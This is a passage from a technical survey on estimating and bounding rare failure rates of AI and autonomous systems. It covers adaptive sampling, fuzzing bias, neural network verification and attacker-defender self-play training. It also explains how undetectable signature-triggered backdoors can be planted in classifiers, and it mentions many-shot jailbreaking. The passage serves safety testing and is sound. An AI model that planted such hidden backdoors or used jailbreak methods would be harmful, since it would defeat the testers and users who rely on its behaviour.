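The methods so far require the tester to have some idea of where the failures are. Adaptive methods instead search for them during the test, and two of these are especially common.

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of proposals with adjustable settings, such as normal distributions with a movable center. The tester runs a batch of tests and moves the settings towards the runs that failed. If none failed, the method temporarily relaxes the definition of failure. For the braking car, the tester might run 1,000 encounters and treat the 100 with the smallest gaps as failures, even if the car stopped three metres short in all of them. The tester then fits a proposal to those 100 and draws the next batch from it. The gaps in that batch are smaller, so the tester tightens the definition. The tester repeats this until failure means actual contact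 with the pedestrian, then uses the final proposal for importance sampling.

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones:

p = P(gap < 3 m) × P(gap < 2 m, given gap < 3 m) × … × P(contact, given the previous level).

If there are six factors of 1 in 10 each, p is one in a million. The tester runs 1,000 encounters, keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, and makes 1,000 new ones by copying and slightly varying those 100, rejecting any variation whose gap is above the threshold. The tester repeats this step at each level, so six levels take about 6,000 runs. If the draws at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and random simulation would need about 18 million runs to match that. In practice the copies resemble one another, which makes the error larger.

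According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), splitting and importance sampling both date from the 1950s, and versions of splitting that choose their levels during the test appeared in the 2000s. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that when the levels are fixed in advance, the product of the estimated factors is an unbiased estimate of p. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove the same in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* for a version that repeatedly replaces the worst few runs with better ones. Their proof assumes that the replacements follow exactly the right distribution, which copying and varying runs achieves only approximately.

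Both methods need a graded measure of how close each run came to failing. If runs are only marked pass or fail, all passing runs tie, so the tester can't pick the 100 of 1,000 that came closest to failure or set a level between "anything" and "failure". Uesato and colleagues had this problem with their simulated humanoid, which fell so rarely that fitting a proposal with the cross-entropy method would have taken more attempts than its entire training. They instead trained their predictor on earlier versions of the humanoid, because those fell more often. This works only if the earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

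Even a search guided by a graded signal can miss some of the failures. Owen ran the cross-entropy method on a case with two equally likely failing regions, using ten batches of 1,000. The proposal drifted towards one region, and the estimate came out at about half the true value. Splitting can miss failures in the same way. If the braking car's smallest gaps all come from fast approaches to pedestrians in black jackets, the 100 surviving runs contain no reflective strips, and small variations on them may never introduce any. Arief and colleagues warn that both methods can underestimate the failure rate without anyone noticing.

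When combining results from several rounds, testers usually give more weight to rounds with a smaller variance, but they have only an estimate of each variance. A round that missed the heavy failures will produce low estimates of both p and the variance, so this method would give more weight to the rounds that are most wrong. Owen recommends weighting round k by √k, which under fairly general assumptions increases the variance by at most 12.5% compared with the best choice of weights.

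Newer methods fit a statistical model to the graded signal to predict the results of runs they haven't made. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the same runs to train this model and to improve the proposal. They prove that the proposal approaches the perfect one as the number of runs grows, but this doesn't limit how much the proposal could have missed after a fixed number of runs.

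### When an adaptive search finds nothing

If a search makes n runs and finds no failures, we can report that p is at most 3/n only if the search's tests are at least as likely to fail as ordinary ones. Suppose engineers have repaired region A, while the rest of the input space still fails once in a million runs. A search that keeps returning to A makes 10 million runs there, and all of them pass. The formula gives a limit of 3 in 10 million, but the true p is about 10 in 10 million. Repeating this search would give a limit that is too low every time, whereas a valid 95% limit may be too low only one time in twenty.

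The 3/n limit is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial bound. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify learned control policies and states that the runs must be independent and all have the same chance of failing. An adaptive search breaks these conditions by design, since each result changes where it looks next.

Software testers have studied the consequences most closely in greybox fuzzing. A greybox fuzzer saves inputs that reach new parts of a program's code and alters them to make more inputs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) asked how likely such a fuzzer is to find an error if it runs a little longer after finding none. They found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially understate this risk. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude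 longer.

They call the cause *adaptive bias*. As the fuzzer learns, it becomes more likely to find a given error, so its early runs are a poor guide to its present chances. For example, a fuzzer might make 990,000 inputs that all fail a format check at the start of the program, then find one that passes and make 10,000 more by varying it. Treating all million runs alike gives a limit of 3 in a million on the chance that the next input reveals an error. But only the last 10,000 came from the fuzzer's current distribution, and if that distribution stayed fixed throughout them, they support only a weaker limit of 3 in 10,000.

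Böhme and colleagues argue for estimating the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input reaches new code, as an upper bound on the chance that this input reveals an error. They also introduce estimators that account for adaptive bias. The recent rate of discovery is difficult to measure directly. In an example in *STADS*, it changes by orders of magnitude within seconds, and averaging over a longer period smooths the swings but increases the bias.

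Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only errors that the fuzzer can trigger. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, its residual risk can fall to zero while the vulnerability remains. A stopping rule doesn't provide the missing guarantee either. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, discusses ending a campaign when it covers fewer than, say, 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it puts no limit on p.

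### A valid limit from weighted runs

A tester can get a valid limit on the failure rate from an adaptive search by dividing the work into two stages. In the first, the tester searches for failures and uses the results to choose a proposal distribution. In the second, the tester freezes that distribution and draws new runs from it, and only these new runs count towards the limit.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* gives a formula for the second stage. The runs must be independent draws from the frozen proposal. The tester must be able to calculate P(x) and Q(x), because the formula needs exact weights. And the weights need a cap, which mixing in a share λ of ordinary draws provides. Binomial bounds no longer apply, because a weighted failure can count as any number up to 1/λ. With confidence 1 − β,

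p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3λ(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

If none of the n runs fails, p̂ and V are both zero, but the last term remains. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6/(λn), or 17/n when half the draws are ordinary. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. The mixed proposal draws every input at least λ times as often as real use does, so each run fails with probability at least λp. After n runs without a failure, λp is at most 3/n, so p is at most 3/(λn), or 6/n when half the draws are ordinary. This is twice the limit from n ordinary draws. The n/2 ordinary draws alone would also give 6/n, so the adversarial draws don't lower the limit when no run fails.

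The weighted formula is useful when the test finds failures and a good proposal keeps V small. The limit can then approach p faster than a binomial bound does, as it did in the paper's simulated cruise-control test. But a better proposal doesn't shrink the last term, so a limit of one in a million takes millions of runs however good the search was. The 90-fold saving in the two-region example depended on the rest of the input space being safe, and a tester who doesn't know whether it is safe has to check with ordinary draws.

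Getting a smaller upper limit on p from fewer runs requires an assumption about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues assume that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. For instance, if the car stops in time at some speed and distance, it will also stop when it is slower and further away. Their method counts an input as safe only if a run at least as extreme has passed, treats all other inputs as failures, and uses importance sampling to estimate their combined probability. The result is an upper limit on p, apart from sampling error, and the number of runs needed grows with a power of log(1/p) instead of with 1/p. If the classifier that identifies safe inputs is weak, the limit is too high but still valid. If the assumption is wrong, the limit can be too low. In the IIHS tests, for example, the Honda CR-V braked less at 20 lux than at 10 lux. A tester who treated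 darkness as the more extreme condition could have passed the car at 10 lux and wrongly counted 20 lux as safe.

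## Finding every failure: the conditions, and the cost of enumeration

The limits discussed so far concern how often a system fails. Developers who want to find and repair every failure need a different kind of guarantee. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove one for AI systems that developers test and repair in repeated rounds.

### The discovery-floor theorem

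Suppose a system fails on N inputs. The theorem assumes that in every round, each remaining failure has at least a fixed chance e of turning up, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This chance is the *discovery floor* (e is a probability here, not the constant 2.718). It also assumes that the developers repair each failure they find before the next round, and that repaired failures stay repaired. The chance that any failure remains after t rounds is then at most

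N(1 − e)^t.

The proof starts with a single failure. It survives each round with probability at most 1 − e, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that at least one of the N failures survives can't be more than the sum of their separate chances, which gives the formula. To bring this chance down to d, the tester needs

t = ln(N/d) / e rounds.

With 10,000 failures and a floor of 1 in 1,000, about 12,200 rounds give 95% confidence that none remains. With a single failure, the formula gives 3/e rounds, which is the 3/n limit solved for n. The number of failures matters little because it is inside the logarithm, so ten times as many would add only 2,300 rounds. Halving the floor doubles the number of rounds.

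The rounds don't have to be independent. A search may learn from its results and favor some inputs, as long as each remaining failure's chance of being found in the next round, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or above the floor. The theorem therefore applies to adaptive searches, which the 3/n limit excludes.

The floor can even shrink over time, if it shrinks slowly enough. If the chance of finding a particular failure in round t is 1/(t + 1), the chance that it remains unfound after n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. If the chance in round t is 1/(t + 1)², the failure has a 50% chance of never being found. Majumdar and Chavan show that eventual discovery is certain when the chances add up to infinity. They warn that when an organization combines several testing methods, a method that could find a failure may still never find it if the organization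 uses that method less and less.

Repairs don't have to work every time either. If a repair succeeds with probability r, the floor becomes e × r, provided that unsuccessful repairs don't undo earlier repairs. But if repaired failures can return, testing may never finish. Suppose that in each round, each remaining failure has a 1% chance of being found and each repaired one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming back. Out of 10,000 failures, about 100 will be present at any time, however long testing goes on.

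Language models may well break this condition, since further training can disrupt earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest rerunning every recorded failure after each update, along with some harmless inputs, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything. These reruns check only the recorded inputs. If the system's outputs are random, a single successful rerun doesn't show that the repair is reliable.

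### Input spaces that keep growing

The theorem also requires a fixed, finite set of inputs. That set grows when developers let a model accept longer prompts, which makes possible attacks that were once too long, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the behavior the attacker wants.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for this case. If each failure has its own discovery floor from the moment it becomes possible, then with probability 1 the tester eventually finds it. The same holds for all failures up to any fixed prompt length. But the tester may never reach a point where no failures remain. Suppose every round makes 10 new failing inputs possible, and each has a 1% chance of discovery per round. Each lasts 100 rounds on average, so about 1,000 are present at any time, and an attacker needs only one.

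### When one repair clears a whole failure mode

Repairing failures one at a time is slow because the last few take so long to find. Suppose 10,000 inputs fail and each test draws one of them at random, including those already repaired. When k failures remain, finding the next one takes 10,000/k draws on average. Summing this from k = 10,000 down to k = 1 gives about 98,000 draws. The first half of the failures takes about 6,900 draws, and the last failure alone takes 10,000.

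Now suppose the failures fall into 100 failure modes of 100 inputs each, and repairing one input repairs its whole mode. The same calculation with 100 in place of 10,000 gives about 520 draws, nearly 190 times fewer. This total and the earlier one count only draws that land on one of the original failing inputs. If one test in a million does so, the totals become about 98 billion tests when each input is repaired separately and 520 million when each repair fixes a whole mode.

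Most of the saving depends on the modes being about equally common. A mode that appears in one in 10,000 draws takes 10,000 draws to find on average, however quickly the others are found. The repair must also cover the whole mode. Blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that a claim about a family of attacks needs its own argument.

### Where a discovery floor could come from

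Test results can't show that a floor exists, because a search that never tries reflective strips gives the same results for the car with the braking fault as for a sound one. Majumdar and Chavan also note that using more varied attacks doesn't guarantee that a search meets the condition.

Random simulation does supply a floor, which is the probability of the rarest failure. The braking car's 20 failing inputs have a combined probability of one in a million. If they are equally common, each has a probability of one in 20 million, which is then the floor, and by the theorem it takes about 120 million runs to find all 20 with 95% confidence. If one repair fixes them all, 3 million runs are enough, because only one of them has to be found. If a share λ of the draws in an adversarial search are ordinary ones, the search has a floor of at least λ times that of random simulation. Real use also supplies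 a floor, since users will eventually hit any failure that keeps coming up, but by then the failure may have done harm.

Drawing uniformly from the grid gives each of the 100,000 inputs a floor of 1 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know how many of them fail, so to be safe N has to be 100,000, and the formula asks for 1.45 million runs. Running each input once takes only 100,000 and leaves no doubt. In the terms of the theorem, enumeration is a single round with a floor of 1. (The equilibrium guarantees in the next section face a similar problem, since confirming that a generator has no better attack means checking the attacks it hasn't tried.)

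### What enumeration costs

The braking car has four parameters. Most input spaces are far larger, as the table shows. It assumes a rate of a million tests a second and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Input space | Number of inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 2-token prompts | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| All 3-token prompts | 125 trillion | 4 years |
| All 4-token prompts | 6.25 × 10^18 | 198,000 years |
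| 20 driving parameters with 10 values each | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |

Faster computers only slightly increase the length of prompts that can be searched in full. A machine a million times as fast could run all 4-token prompts in 72 days, but would need about 9,900 years to run all 5-token prompts. Real prompts often have hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The driving grid also leaves gaps, because speed and distance vary continuously. Even after 10^20 tests, the tester has no proof about a speed between two grid values.

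### Testing every combination of a few parameters

A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t parameters appears at least once. It is based on the idea that most faults depend on only a few parameters.

For the driving grid with t = 2, the 20 parameters form 190 pairs with 100 combinations of values each, or 19,000 in total. A single test covers 190 of them, so the tester needs at least 100 tests, and 981 are enough. If the tester draws n tests at random, the expected number of missing combinations is 19,000 × 0.99^n, which is below 1 when n is 981, so some set of 981 tests must miss none. For t = 3, the same argument shows that about 14,000 tests are enough.

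*Lecture 2* (Park, 2026), from a software testing course at Korea University, gives bounds on the size of a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters. With k parameters of v values each, the array needs at least v^t tests, and the number required grows no faster than t · v^t · log(kv). Adding parameters therefore requires few extra tests, while raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.

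If the system always gives the same result for the same input, and some combination of t or fewer values causes a failure whatever the other parameters are, at least one of these few thousand tests will fail. A covering array does not guarantee finding failures that need more than t values at once. The braking car fails only when the clothing, lighting, speed and distance are all wrong, so an array with t = 3 can miss the fault even though it needs at least 20,000 tests. With t = 4, the array is the full grid of 100,000 tests.

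### Letting one run cover its neighbors

If similar inputs give similar results, the tester can also infer something about nearby inputs from one passing run. To prove anything about those inputs, the tester needs a limit on how fast the result can change as the input changes.

Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and the gap between car and pedestrian changes by at most 10 metres per unit of change in whichever parameter changes most. If a run leaves a gap of one metre, the car can't hit the pedestrian on any input that differs by less than 0.1 in every parameter. Each such run covers a box 0.2 wide, so testing every combination of five values per parameter is enough, as long as every run leaves a gap of at least a metre. That makes 25 runs for two parameters, 3,125 for five and about 95 trillion for 20. At a million runs a second, 20 parameters would take three years, compared with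 3.2 million years for the grid. Unlike the grid, these runs also cover the values in between, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

This reasoning also makes it useful to know the dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball containing no test point. If the dispersion is below 0.1 and every test run leaves a margin of at least a metre, no input fails. But Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to calculate in many dimensions.

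The limit of 10 metres is hard to justify. Past runs show only the fastest change the tester has seen, and a learned system can change abruptly. The isolated error that Dreossi and colleagues found among correct classifications would break such a limit. A change of clothing, which has no natural scale, could also break it.

A less demanding approach estimates how smooth the system is and reports its uncertainty. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) divides a driving scenario's parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. Earlier methods cut the space into cells and assumed that all inputs in a cell give the same result. One of them used 33 steps for each of two parameters. At that resolution, five parameters would require 39 million cells.

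Tu and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the smallest distance between the car and other road users. For any untested input, the model gives a predicted distance and an uncertainty. The method marks an input as safe if the model gives a high enough probability that the distance is at least one metre, unsafe if it gives a high enough probability that the distance is less, and unknown otherwise. It next tests an input where the uncertainty is large or the predicted distance is close to one metre, because those tests help most to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

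In ten simulated scenarios with five parameters each, 1,000 tests per scenario were enough to classify 94% of the space. The method found 59% of the failing inputs, against 25% for a coarse grid and 24% for a covering array with t = 2. But about 6% of the inputs it marked as safe were failures (19% with the grid). That error rate may be low enough to show engineers where to look, but it is far too high to rule out failures at one in a million.

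The comparison also provides little evidence about very small failing regions. Tu and colleagues built the "true" map by running each scenario on a fine grid and interpolating between the grid points, so a failing region smaller than a grid cell could be missing from that map too.

Later work, such as Renganathan and Booth's method in the previous section, uses such predictions only to decide where to sample. Errors in the model then make the estimate of p less precise, whereas errors in a map directly change which conditions it marks as safe.

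### Proofs about neural networks

Verification software treats the network as a set of equations and tries to prove that no input in a region breaks a rule. A typical rule is that a classifier must give a photograph the same label after any small change to its pixels. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main technique, bound propagation. The software starts with a range for each input value and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's output. If no output within the final ranges breaks the rule, the rule holds for every input in the region.

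The calculated ranges are often too wide. In one of their examples, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and difference, and the next adds these two results. The total is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. Software that tracks only ranges calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, then adds those ranges to get −4 to 4. This excess can build up over many layers until the software can't rule out a failure that doesn't exist. Better methods record how each value depends on the original inputs, which avoids the error in this example.

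An incomplete verifier stops at this point and may answer "unknown". A complete verifier splits the problem into parts and repeats the calculation on each until it finds a proof or a failing input. It often splits on individual neurons. The common ReLU neuron passes positive values on and replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases. Fifty such neurons can create more than a quadrillion cases, so splitting can take exponential time, as enumeration does.

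#### Hardness in the worst case

Researchers have known since 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-hard even if no layer has more than four neurons. The paper also studies networks whose output becomes their next input, as when a controller steers a vehicle step by step. If the number of steps is unlimited, no program can correctly determine in every case whether such a system can reach a forbidden state, which means the problem is undecidable.

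The results are no better for transformers, the architecture that language models use. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that, for one idealized class of transformers, deciding whether two of them always behave identically is EXPSPACE-complete, which is well above NP in difficulty. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers that calculate with unlimited precision. These proofs use networks specially constructed to contain very large counters, and excluding such networks might make the problem easier.

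#### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers do much better on networks that people actually train, and an annual competition measures how well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems and that a tool called α,β-CROWN won. It won again in 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, giving proofs for 1,982 and failing inputs for 1,182. The time limit averaged less than two and a half minutes per problem. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

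The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. Five years earlier, Corso and colleagues had considered networks with millions of parameters generally too large to verify.

One proof can cover far more inputs than any test could. Some of the competition's problems use color images of 32 by 32 pixels and let each of the 3,072 color values rise or fall by up to two steps out of 255. Each value can then take up to five levels, so a single proof can cover about 10^2,147 images.

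But all of these images are slight variations on one photograph, and each new photograph needs its own proof. A tester who wants to know how often the guarantee holds in use still has to sample photographs. One of the competition's image classifiers labels 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% both correct and safe from changes of two steps. For a similar classifier and changes of up to eight steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. The developers had trained these networks to make such proofs possible. Even so, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% of those for one network, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each problem.

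Proofs for an entire input space exist for small systems. One set of problems in the competition covers every state of some simple control tasks, with two to six inputs and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Such a proof is equivalent to testing every input, including the values between grid points.

The competition's text models are still much simpler than chatbots. They are sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and they receive each sentence as 30 numbers. To represent the ways of rephrasing a sentence, the designers generated variants of it and drew the smallest box that contains every variant's 30 numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it.

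Verifying larger networks takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors. One method halved peak memory but gave much looser ranges in deeper networks. Another kept the original ranges exactly and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. In complete verification, extra settings that the verifier keeps for each neuron use most of the memory, so splitting the network's weights addresses only part of the memory use.

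Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid failing input, and α,β-CROWN had one. The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one. Some problems have answers known in advance. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. The organizers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

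### Failures that no efficient search can find

Some failures are hard to find only because the tester hasn't thought of the right trick. Park's example is a program that fails when a 32-bit number is exactly zero. Random testing needs 4.3 billion draws on average to find the fault, but a tester who starts with special values such as 0 and −1 finds it immediately.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an imaginary model for which no such trick is available. The model calculates the SHA-256 hash of its input, using a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. Suppose that one particular output counts as a failure. A near miss doesn't show where to look next, so an adversarial search can only try inputs one after another, as random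 simulation does. Either method would need about 10^77 attempts.

In a weaker version, the system fails whenever the hash begins with 40 zero bits. Adversarial search and random simulation then both need about 1.1 trillion runs on average to find a failure, or 13 days at a million runs a second. All of this assumes that nobody can work backwards from a hash to an input much faster than by trying inputs. Cryptographers rely on this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

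An attacker can use the same kind of mathematics to plant hidden failures. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how a dishonest developer can add a hidden fault, or backdoor, to any classifier. Their method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier gives the wrong answer when its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. With the key, the developer can make the classifier fail on any input by changing that input slightly.

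A tester who found a failing input without the key would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse). Under that assumption, no efficient tester without the key can find any input on which the two classifiers differ, even by comparing them side by side.

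Random simulation does no better, because a random input almost never contains a valid signature. At a common security level, forging one takes about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts. The 3/n limit still holds, because the backdoor almost never opens by chance, so p is close to zero in ordinary use. But an attacker with the key doesn't draw inputs from the operating distribution. The factor w, by which failing inputs become more common, is then so large that the 3w/n limit is uninformative.

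A complete verifier would also get stuck. It can't prove that no failing inputs exist, because they do, and finding one would again mean forging a signature. But an engineer who studied the network's structure might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor from such inspection in some simpler kinds of model. For one called random Fourier features, the dishonest developer changes only the random numbers used in training. Even someone with the training data and every parameter of the finished model can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. This result needs a stronger assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. They prove a similar result for simple ReLU networks, assuming that sparse principal component analysis, another statistical problem, is hard.

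If the assumptions hold, the proofs rule out any efficient method that finds every failure in every network. Somebody has to build these backdoors deliberately, though, and the proofs don't show that ordinary training produces failures this well hidden.

### Estimating risk without finding a failing input

Nobody can find an input with a chosen SHA-256 hash, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy. The output behaves like 256 random bits, so the probability is about 1 in 2^256. Wu and Hilton similarly want to estimate the probability of a neural network's failure from its internal activity instead of from examples of the failure.

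Suppose a model fails only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high in one run in 1,000. In 10,000 runs, a tester will see each signal high about ten times but will probably never see both high at once. If the signals are independent, the tester can still estimate the failure probability without seeing a failure, by multiplying 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 to get one in a million.

Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind records the model's activations, the numbers passed to its final layer, on n ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real records into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial records that would lead to the unwanted output. By sorting the records, a computer can find this share without checking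 every combination.

The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the signals are independent. Two signals can be uncorrelated in ordinary runs but rise together on a rare kind of input, and then the estimate may be far too low. If the model can never produce both signals at once, the estimate is too high. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small language models, importance sampling was more accurate.

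They still consider the approach worth pursuing because it could work where searching can't. It also suggests a new way to make models safer. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability, even without a failing input. Adversarial training, the usual method, needs examples of the failure.

The strongest backdoors would defeat this approach too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for random Fourier features, no efficient method can tell models with a backdoor from clean ones if their assumption holds. That would rule out any efficient estimate that is reliably higher for models with a backdoor, since a tester could use it to tell them apart.

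## Games between an attack generator and a learning defender

Adversarial training needs examples of failures, and developers can train a second model to supply them. This sets up a game between a *generator*, which proposes tests, and a *learner*, which trains on the results. In one version, the learner predicts where a fixed system will fail. In another, the learner is the system under test, and training on each failure is meant to remove it. A theorem about this second version guarantees a safe reply to every prompt, which random simulation cannot guarantee.

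### Predicting the failures of a fixed system

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) searches for failures with two neural networks. One benchmark system is a car's automatic transmission, where an input is 30 seconds of throttle and brake settings. A requirement might be that the speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each run gets a score from 0 to 1, which is 0 if the run breaks the requirement and close to 0 if it nearly does.

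OGAN starts with some random tests and trains the learner to predict a test's score from its input. It then trains the generator to turn random noise into inputs with a predicted score of zero. Next, it runs one of these inputs on the real system and adds the true score to the learner's data. If the prediction was wrong, the true score gives the learner a correction at that input. OGAN then retrains both networks and repeats the process until it reaches its limit on runs.

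Any failure OGAN reports is real, because it comes from a run of the actual system. But the search can miss faults, so Peltomäki and Porres call this kind of testing sound but not complete. The generator can get stuck on inputs that almost make the system fail. Ideally it would produce all failing inputs equally often, but the training objective doesn't require this. A generator that turned all noise into the same failing input would fully satisfy the objective. OGAN can also draw a share of its tests at random, which on a finite input space gives the discovery floor described in the previous section.

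OGAN tests a system that does not change, so all of its runs are evidence about the same system. When the system under test is learning, each update creates a new system. To put an upper limit on the final model's failure probability, a tester has to freeze that model and test it on new inputs.

### The equilibrium theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a game in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to try to get harmful answers, and harmless requests to try to get refusals. As the defender, it replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model labels the exchange, and the language model learns from the result in both roles. The game includes harmless requests because a defender that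 saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

The theorem concerns a simplified version of this game. The judge gives each reply a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker's objective is to minimize the average score, V, and the defender's is to maximize it. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The theorem is that, at such an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

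The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt x. An attacker that sent only x would then bring the average score down to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching to x, so V must already be −1.
3. The defender could then raise V to 0 by refusing every prompt. It can gain by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

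The third step depends on the score for refusing. If the judge gave an unhelpful reply the same score as an unsafe one, refusing would also score −1, and the defender would have no reason to switch. The argument shows only that the defender scores at least as much on every prompt as it can guarantee by refusing.

In the actual training, the defender gains or loses an amount a depending on whether its reply is harmless, and b depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. On a harmless prompt, a refusal earns a − b and a harmful answer earns b − a. If a and b are equal, both earn zero, so a score of zero no longer shows that a reply is safe. The theorem applies directly only if a is larger than b.

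### A game with three prompts

The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their replies partly at random. For such models, the same argument shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0.

A game with three prompts shows the difference. On prompt 1, the defender's best option is to refuse, which scores 0. On prompts 2 and 3, an excellent safe reply would score 1. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt 1, and the defender refuses it. The defender would give the excellent reply to prompt 2. It would give the excellent reply to prompt 3 only half the time and an unsafe one otherwise, for an average score of 0.

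This is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker can't gain by switching, because no prompt averages below 0. The defender can't gain either, because it only receives prompt 1 and already gives its best reply. But the defender would still fail half the time if it received prompt 3.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) rules this out with a stricter condition called a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. The defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. On prompt 3, always giving the excellent reply would raise the average from 0 to 1, so the half-and-half strategy no longer qualifies.

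Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. A random mix of replies can be a best response only if every reply in it earns the highest available score, which is at least the fallback's score and therefore at least 0. So every reply the defender might give is safe.

The defender is safe whatever the attacker does, because the definition requires it to give the best possible reply to every input. The stronger conclusion therefore comes from a stronger assumption. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate one by training the attacker and defender in turns.

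Training can also converge without reaching either kind of equilibrium. In a modified version of the game, for example, refusing, which scores 0, is the defender's best option on all three prompts. The defender starts out replying unsafely to all of them, and the attacker sends prompts 1 and 2 equally often but never sends prompt 3.

| Prompt | Share of attacks | Score before training | Score after training |
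|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | −1 | −1 |

The defender learns to refuse the prompts it receives, and the average score rises from −1 to 0. The attacker's two prompts now do equally badly, so its training no longer favors either. Neither player has any data on prompt 3, so training stops changing either player while the failure remains.

This is an equilibrium of a smaller game with only prompts 1 and 2. In the full game, the attacker could lower the average to −1 by switching to prompt 3. A real language model might learn from the first two prompts to refuse the third. Developers count on this sort of generalization, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

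### Near an equilibrium

Real training would at best come close to an equilibrium. Suppose each player's average score is within g of the best it could achieve against the other. Refusing everything would give the defender at least 0, so V is at least −g. Sending only prompt x would improve the attacker's result by at most g, so

average score on x ≥ V − g ≥ −2g.

With g = 0.01, the average score on a prompt can fall to −0.02. If every safe reply scores 0, up to 2% of the replies to that prompt can be unsafe. But if safe replies can score as high as 1, they can offset unsafe ones, and up to 51% of the replies can be unsafe.

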